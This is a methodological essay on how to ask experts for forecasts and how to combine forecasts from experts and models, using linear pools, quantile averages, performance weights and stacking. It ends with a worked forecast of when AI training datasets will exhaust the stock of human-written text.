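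The wording has to make clear whose opinion the expert is forecasting. Some surveys ask panellists to predict what the panel will believe, because observation can't settle the question. An expert who expects 20% of a panel to blame data for a slowdown hasn't given a 20% chance that data will cause one. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first LEAP report because it had mishandled a question of this kind, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

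Summaries can lose nuance even when they report results correctly. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment says that the Institute's blog post on a 2026 survey made superforecasters sound more bullish than the full report did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter. Readers can check its complaint only because the Institute published the full report.

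### Reasons, and who has seen the model

In the 2022 paper, Villalobos and colleagues listed eight reasons their model could be wrong, including better data efficiency, slower growth in compute, synthetic data and the road video that self-driving cars would record. Each would delay the crossing or make the shortage less serious. When all the known reasons for doubt point the same way, the forecaster should move the central estimate as well as widen the range.

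The list also lacked any reason why text might run short sooner. Overtraining and the blocking of crawlers both turned out to matter, and an interviewer might have heard about them by asking for two reasons in each direction. Reasons are worth recording even when experts agree on the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute found that panellists with similar forecasts often disagreed deeply about the causes. Some saw the boom in data centres as a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in large revenues. New evidence about revenue should affect the two groups' forecasts differently.

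An interviewer should record what each expert had already read. The 20% came from people at the organisation that built the model, so it isn't an independent check on the crossing date. Outside forecasters may not be independent either. Villalobos and colleagues thank Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland, both well-known forecasters, for comments on their 2024 paper. If either of them later gave a date close to 2028, the agreement would add little evidence beyond the model's own.

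The same doubt applies to other forecasts. LEAP's median expert expects the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, and the International Energy Agency projects 62 to 108. This agreement is less reassuring because many of the experts had probably seen the Agency's numbers. A simple precaution is to ask experts for estimates both before and after showing them the model, and to keep both sets of answers.

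## Rules for combining forecasts

A forecaster who has different forecasts from a model and from experts needs a rule to combine them into a single forecast. The choice of rule can nearly halve a probability or move a date by years, and the right rule depends on why the forecasts differ.

### Pooling a yes-or-no question

Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance that a lack of data will slow the growth of training compute by 2040, and another gives 2%. The linear pool averages the probabilities:

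(0.20 + 0.02)/2 = 0.11

The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the odds. A 20% chance means odds of 0.25 (one to four), and a 2% chance means odds of 0.0204 (one to 49). The geometric mean is the square root of their product:

√(0.25 × 0.0204) = 0.0714

Converting back to a probability gives 0.0714/1.0714, or 6.7%.

People sometimes take the geometric mean of the probabilities instead, which gives √(0.20 × 0.02), or 6.3%, for "yes". The same calculation for "no" gives √(0.80 × 0.98), or 88.5%, so the two add up to only about 95%. Dividing both by their total makes them add up to 100% and raises "yes" to 6.7%, the same answer as the logarithmic pool.

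The linear pool makes sense if one of the two forecasters has the right picture of the world and each is equally likely to be that one. The chance of a slowdown is then half of 20% plus half of 2%, or 11%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and can't tell which to trust. The linear pool produces 5.5% and the logarithmic pool 3.2%.

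The logarithmic pool also has the drawback that its probability for one answer can depend on how the question divides up the other answers. Suppose the forecaster who gave a 20% chance of a slowdown caused by data splits the rest into 70% for a slowdown with some other cause and 10% for no slowdown, while the one who gave 2% splits the rest into 8% and 90%. Taking the geometric mean for each of the three answers and rescaling the results to add up to one gives 10.5% for a slowdown caused by data. With a single "no" answer the pool gave 6.7%, although both forecasters' probabilities for a slowdown caused by data are the same in each case. The linear pool gives 11% either way.

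Advocates of the logarithmic pool point out that it handles new evidence consistently. Suppose a new result is four times as likely if a slowdown is coming as if it isn't. Both forecasters multiply their odds by four, which takes them to 50% and 7.5%, and the logarithmic pool of those is 22%. Pooling first and then multiplying the pooled odds by four also gives 22%. The linear pool gives 29% if the forecasters update before pooling and 33% if they pool first, but these differ only because the weights stayed equal. The forecaster who said 20% gave the new result a higher probability than the other did, and so should get more weight. With that adjustment, the linear pool gives 33% in both orders.

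The linear pool suits forecasters who hold different theories, such as two people who disagree about whether synthetic data can ever replace human text. The logarithmic pool makes more sense when forecasters share a theory but have each judged the same evidence a little differently.

### Pooling dates

The same issue is easier to see with dates. Suppose two sources give normal distributions for the date of the crossing, one with a mean of 2028 and a standard deviation of one year, and the other with a mean of 2036 and a standard deviation of three years.

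The linear pool averages the probability that each source gives to every date. Its variance is the average of the two variances plus the variance of the two means:

(1² + 3²)/2 + 4² = 21

The standard deviation is therefore about 4.6 years. The distribution has two humps, one at each source's date.

A forecaster can instead combine the quantiles by averaging the two sources' 10% dates, their medians, their 90% dates and so on. If both distributions are normal, the result is also normal, and its mean and standard deviation are the averages of the two sources' values, here 2032 and two years. The logarithmic pool multiplies the two curves together, takes the square root and rescales the result.

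| Rule | Mean | Standard deviation | 80% interval | Chance of a crossing within a year of 2032 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear pool | 2032.0 | 4.6 | 2027.2–2038.5 | 6% |
| Quantile average | 2032.0 | 2.0 | 2029.4–2034.6 | 38% |
| Logarithmic pool | 2028.8 | 1.3 | 2027.1–2030.5 | 5% |

The quantile average is centred on 2032 and puts 38% of the probability within a year of that date, although one source gave those two years 0.1% and the other 11%. It also has a narrower spread than the forecast centred on 2036. The logarithmic pool ends up close to 2028 because it gives nine times as much weight to the narrower forecast, which is dangerous unless there is good reason to trust that forecast's precision.

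Changing the weights also has a different effect under each rule. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) illustrates this with two normal distributions. As weight shifts from one distribution to the other, quantile averaging moves a single peak between them, while the linear pool lowers one peak and raises the other.

### When to average quantiles

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) makes the main case for averaging quantiles. It proves that the quantile average has the same mean as the linear pool, which averages probabilities, but always has a lower variance. In tests on professional economists' forecasts of growth and inflation, the quantile average did better both where the linear pool was too wide and where it was too narrow.

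The linear pool is too wide when the individual forecasts are already well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as the forecasters say. The pool adds the disagreement between forecasts to uncertainty that was already the right size. The extra width helps when the forecasters are overconfident, but only to the extent that they disagree. If overconfident forecasters all say 2028, the pool will be overconfident too.

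Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, found the opposite in 49 studies of expert judgement. The experts gave ranges for 580 quantities in their own fields whose true values the researchers knew or later learned. Cooke tested whether the true values fell inside the pooled ranges about as often as they should. Quantile averages failed at the 5% level in 28 studies, and equally weighted linear pools failed in two. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would fail two or three times out of 49 by chance. About three quarters of the individual experts failed, which helps explain why the linear pool's extra width was so useful.

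The two results probably differ because the experts disagreed more in one set of panels than in the other. Economists who forecast next year's inflation work from the same published figures and usually make fairly similar forecasts. In Cooke's studies, experts' ranges often didn't overlap. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the quantiles gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely.

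*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes a family of rules between the linear pool and the quantile average, and suggests using past performance to choose among them for each use. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) describes the evidence as mixed.

Past performance can't show which rule works best for forecasting data exhaustion, because nobody has yet observed data running out. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they project an outbreak under a policy that the government may never adopt. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* recommends choosing a rule based on why the forecasts disagree. Averaging quantiles is suitable when the forecasts are noisy estimates of the same thing, because it reduces the noise. The linear pool is better when the differences reflect real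 uncertainty about how the world works, because it preserves them.

By that standard, the linear pool is the right choice for rival models of demand. Villalobos and colleagues used it to combine their two projections of the largest dataset in each year:

F(size) = ½ × F_historical(size) + ½ × F_compute(size)

F is the probability that the largest dataset is no bigger than a given size. Compute growth will either slow enough to bend the curve or it won't. A path halfway between these outcomes is not more likely just because it lies between the two models' projections. Averaging quantiles would have cut the forecast's late tail.

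Quantile averaging is useful for estimating a case that falls between two existing forecasts. In Cooke's example, experts have estimated how far a pollutant spreads at 10 and 20 kilometres downwind, but the user needs an estimate at 15. Similarly, someone with one distribution of dates for compute-optimal training and another for fivefold overtraining could reasonably average the two distributions' quantiles to get a rough forecast for moderate overtraining.

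Averaging single best guesses is riskier than either rule. If nine people expect the crossing in 2030 and one expects it in 2130, the average is 2040, which none of them believes. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, reports that errors in experts' point forecasts have very fat tails, and shows with simulated data that averages from such distributions may never converge, however many values are averaged. An average of dates also can't include an expert who answers "never", whereas the linear pool can, because that expert gives every year a probability of zero. Experts' probabilities for each year can also be combined by taking their median. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that this is better calibrated than the linear pool when the experts are independent and well calibrated.

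### How much weight each source should get

The default is to weight every source equally. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, describes the "forecast combination puzzle", in which weights based on past accuracy should in theory beat a simple average but often do worse in practice. The usual explanation is that forecasters have to estimate the weights from limited data. If the best weights are nearly equal, errors in estimating them reduce accuracy more than tailoring the weights improves it. The problem gets worse when conditions change, because the old weights may no longer be suitable.

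Cooke has long argued for weighting experts by their performance on test questions. An interviewer asks each expert for ranges on the quantities of interest and on about ten test quantities from the same field, whose true values the interviewer knows or will soon learn. Each expert gets one score for statistical accuracy, which measures how plausibly the true values fit the stated ranges, and another for informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges. The weights depend on both scores, so an expert can't get a high weight by giving enormous ranges that always contain the answer or narrow ones that seldom do.

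Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested this on the same 49 studies. They set the weights using 80% of the test questions in each study and scored the pooled forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The performance-weighted forecasts were slightly less accurate statistically but had considerably narrower ranges. The researchers also shuffled the answers among the members of each panel and found that luck alone couldn't explain the differences in performance between experts.

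For point forecasts, most of the benefit came from pooling the experts' whole distributions instead of their best guesses. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as those from the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times as large as those from the equally weighted pool. The performance-weighted pool's error was therefore about 39% smaller than that of the averaged medians, a difference Cooke and colleagues call a 65% improvement. Switching from equal weights to performance weights reduced the error by only about 12%.

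For one question in a study of foodborne illness, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of both pooled distributions were close to 200.

These results come largely from the method's inventor, although the data are public. Suitable test questions are hard to find for data exhaustion. An interviewer could ask about the size of the next Common Crawl archive or the share of a web sample that survives a particular filter. Good answers would justify giving more weight to an expert's estimate of the data stock, but not to their forecasts for the 2030s.

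To combine models, statisticians often use Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by the probability that it is the true one, given the data. Small differences in fit compound quickly. If two demand models start out equally probable and one makes each of 80 past datasets 10% more probable than the other does, it ends up favoured by 1.1^80, or about 2,000 to one. That would be fine if one of the models had to be true, but in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) call the procedure flawed when none of the candidates is true, which is nearly always the case for a forecast like this.

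They recommend stacking instead. A forecaster fits each model with one observation left out, checks how well it predicts that observation, and repeats this for every observation. The weights are those that would have given the combined forecast the best score:

choose w to maximise the sum of log(w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the probability the first model gave to an observation not used to fit it. If one model tends to run too high and another too low, stacking can keep both, whereas model averaging eventually puts all the weight on one. Yao and colleagues found that stacking generally worked better than the alternatives they compared, in simulations and on real data.

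Stacking can't determine how to weight the two demand curves in the 2024 forecast, though. The curves nearly coincide until around 2030, so past datasets provide almost no evidence about which will be right afterwards, when the weights matter. Equal weights are a reasonable starting point, and any departure from them needs an argument about compute, money or developers' plans.

### Counting the same evidence twice

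Weights become misleading when an expert has already used the model. Suppose the model predicts 2028. An expert who would have said 2034 reads the forecast, finds it about as credible as their own view, and answers 2031, which is the equally weighted average. If the forecaster then averages the model's 2028 with the expert's 2031, the result is 2029.5. This gives the model three quarters of the weight, although the expert and the forecaster both thought it deserved half.

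With a larger panel, the model's share is harder to see. If ten experts have each moved halfway towards the model and the forecaster adds the model as an eleventh member, the model gets about 55% of the total weight instead of an equal share of 9%. The cleanest solution is to pool the model with the answers the experts gave before seeing it. If those answers don't exist, the forecaster should use the experts' later answers alone, or add the model with a small weight.

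Shared evidence also makes a pool look more certain than it is if the forecaster treats the sources as independent. For n unbiased forecasts with the same standard deviation σ, whose errors all have correlation ρ with each other, the average has a variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)/n

Averaging ten independent forecasts, each with a standard deviation of two years, would give a standard deviation of 0.6 years. If their errors instead had a correlation of 0.8, the average would have a standard deviation of 1.8 years, about what 1.2 independent forecasts would give. Averaging a thousand such correlated forecasts would barely reduce it.

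A forecaster can estimate the correlations and set the weights accordingly, but *Forecast combinations* reports that weights that ignore correlations have often done better in practice, because people estimate the correlations so badly. Adding ten copies of the same forecast to a linear pool gives that forecast too much weight, but the copies never make the pool narrower than the forecast itself.

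### Pushing the answer towards the extremes

Some forecasters adjust a pooled probability away from 50%, which they call extremizing. The usual method is to raise the pooled odds to a power a that is greater than one:

adjusted odds = (pooled odds)^a

The argument for extremizing is that forecasters often have different evidence. Suppose an event starts at 50%, and two forecasters each learn something different that moves them to 70%. Both pooling rules give 70%. But each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 2.33, so someone who had both would reach odds of 5.4, or 84%. Extremizing with a = 2 also gives 84%.

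But if both forecasters read the same report, they share one piece of evidence, and the right combined forecast is 70%. People who study data exhaustion mostly rely on the same few papers, so their forecasts are closer to this case.

Extremizing can also push a forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose slowdowns of this kind have a base rate of 10%, and two forecasters with separate evidence each put the chance at 20%. Both have evidence that makes a slowdown more likely, so their combined forecast should be higher, at 36%. Extremizing with a = 2 lowers it to 6%, because it moves probabilities away from 50% rather than away from the base rate.

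*Forecast combinations* likewise cites recent work showing that extremizing isn't always appropriate. Extremizing is most defensible when a forecaster has answers to many similar questions and can check which power would have worked. Whether data will slow the growth of compute is a single question with no agreed base rate, so it is better not to extremize the pooled figure.

### A worked forecast

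The example below applies these rules together. The inputs for the stock come from the 2024 forecast, while the starting dataset, the scenarios and their weights are illustrative.

**The forecaster should fix the definition of the crossing.** Here it means the same as in the 2024 forecast, with the dataset measured in distinct tokens of public, human-written text. The forecaster should also name in advance who will judge whether the crossing has happened, since developers may not publish the figures.

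**Elicit the components of the stock.** With the published 95% ranges for the raw stock and the usable share, and a range of 2 to 5 for the gain from repetition, the middle values give

510 trillion × 0.20 × 3.16 ≈ 320 trillion tokens

The standard deviations are 0.31, 0.15 and 0.10 orders of magnitude. If the errors are independent, they combine to

√(0.31² + 0.15² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.36

so the 90% range runs from about 80 trillion to 1,250 trillion tokens. The forecaster should ask whether the errors really are independent. If an expert who is too high on one component is always too high on the others, the standard deviations simply add up, to 0.56.

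Suppose the experts estimate that the largest dataset at the end of 2026 will contain 50 trillion distinct human tokens, with an 80% range of 30 trillion to 80 trillion. The stock is then 6.4 times as large as the dataset, a gap of 0.81 orders of magnitude. Uncertainty about the dataset's size raises the standard deviation of the gap to 0.40.

**Run several demand models.** One continues the historical trend of 0.38 orders of magnitude a year. The other assumes that compute growth slows once training runs stop getting longer, which reduces dataset growth to 0.28. The stock grows by 0.02 a year, or about 5%, so the gap closes at 0.36 a year in the trend model and 0.26 in the compute model. The chance of a crossing within t years is approximately

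Φ((closing rate × t − 0.81)/spread)

spread² = 0.40² + K² × (t + t²/14)

Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the given number of standard deviations. The K² term is the random-walk error from Farmer and Lafond's work on technology costs, based on 14 years of data. K is 0.2 here, the lower of the two values their results suggest for something that grows as fast as training datasets.

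**The combined forecast should include a scenario in which the trend breaks.** Developers might enlarge their datasets by only 0.10 orders of magnitude a year because synthetic data works well or money runs short. The gap would then close by 0.08 orders of magnitude a year. Slower-growing technologies tend to have less noisy records, so K is 0.1 in this scenario. The experts give it a 20% weight, and the other two models get 40% each.

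**A combined forecast should include a chance of no crossing.** If the experts think there is a 5% chance that developers will permanently stop enlarging their datasets before they reach the stock, the probability of each crossing date is multiplied by 0.95.

The scenarios are mutually exclusive, so the linear pool is the right rule for combining them. The table gives the chance of a crossing by the end of each year.

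| By the end of | Trend model | Compute model | Trend break | Two models, equal weights | With 20% on a trend break | With 5% on no crossing as well |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2027 | 16% | 11% | 4% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| 2028 | 43% | 28% | 7% | 36% | 30% | 28% |
| 2029 | 69% | 48% | 10% | 59% | 49% | 46% |
| 2030 | 85% | 65% | 15% | 75% | 63% | 60% |
| 2032 | 97% | 86% | 26% | 91% | 78% | 74% |
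| 2034 | 99% | 94% | 38% | 97% | 85% | 81% |
| 2036 | over 99% | 97% | 50% | 99% | 89% | 84% |
| 2040 | over 99% | 99% | 68% | over 99% | 93% | 89% |

With only the two demand models, the median is August 2029 and the 80% interval runs from late 2027 to September 2032. Giving the trend break a 20% weight moves the median less than half a year, to early 2030, but moves the upper end of the interval five years, to late 2037.

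The median hardly changes because the two main models still supply nearly all the probability in the early years. By 2037 they have contributed 79 percentage points between them and have almost nothing left to add. The pool therefore reaches 90% only when the trend-break scenario has contributed another 11 points, which happens slightly after that scenario's own median.

The exact weight also affects the upper end much more than the median. With 10% on a trend break, the median is October 2029 and the upper end is mid-2034. With 30%, the median is June 2030 and the upper end is late 2040. Experts who disagree over whether to use 10% or 30% therefore differ by eight months on the median and by more than six years on the upper end.

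**The forecaster should report probabilities by year.** The forecast, in the last column, is a 28% chance of a crossing by the end of 2028, 60% by the end of 2030 and 89% by the end of 2040, which leaves 11% for later or never. An 80% interval would run from late 2027 to late 2042, but it would not show that 60% of the probability falls before 2031. The forecaster should also publish the separate columns and the weights, so that a reader who disagrees with one of them can recalculate the combined forecast.
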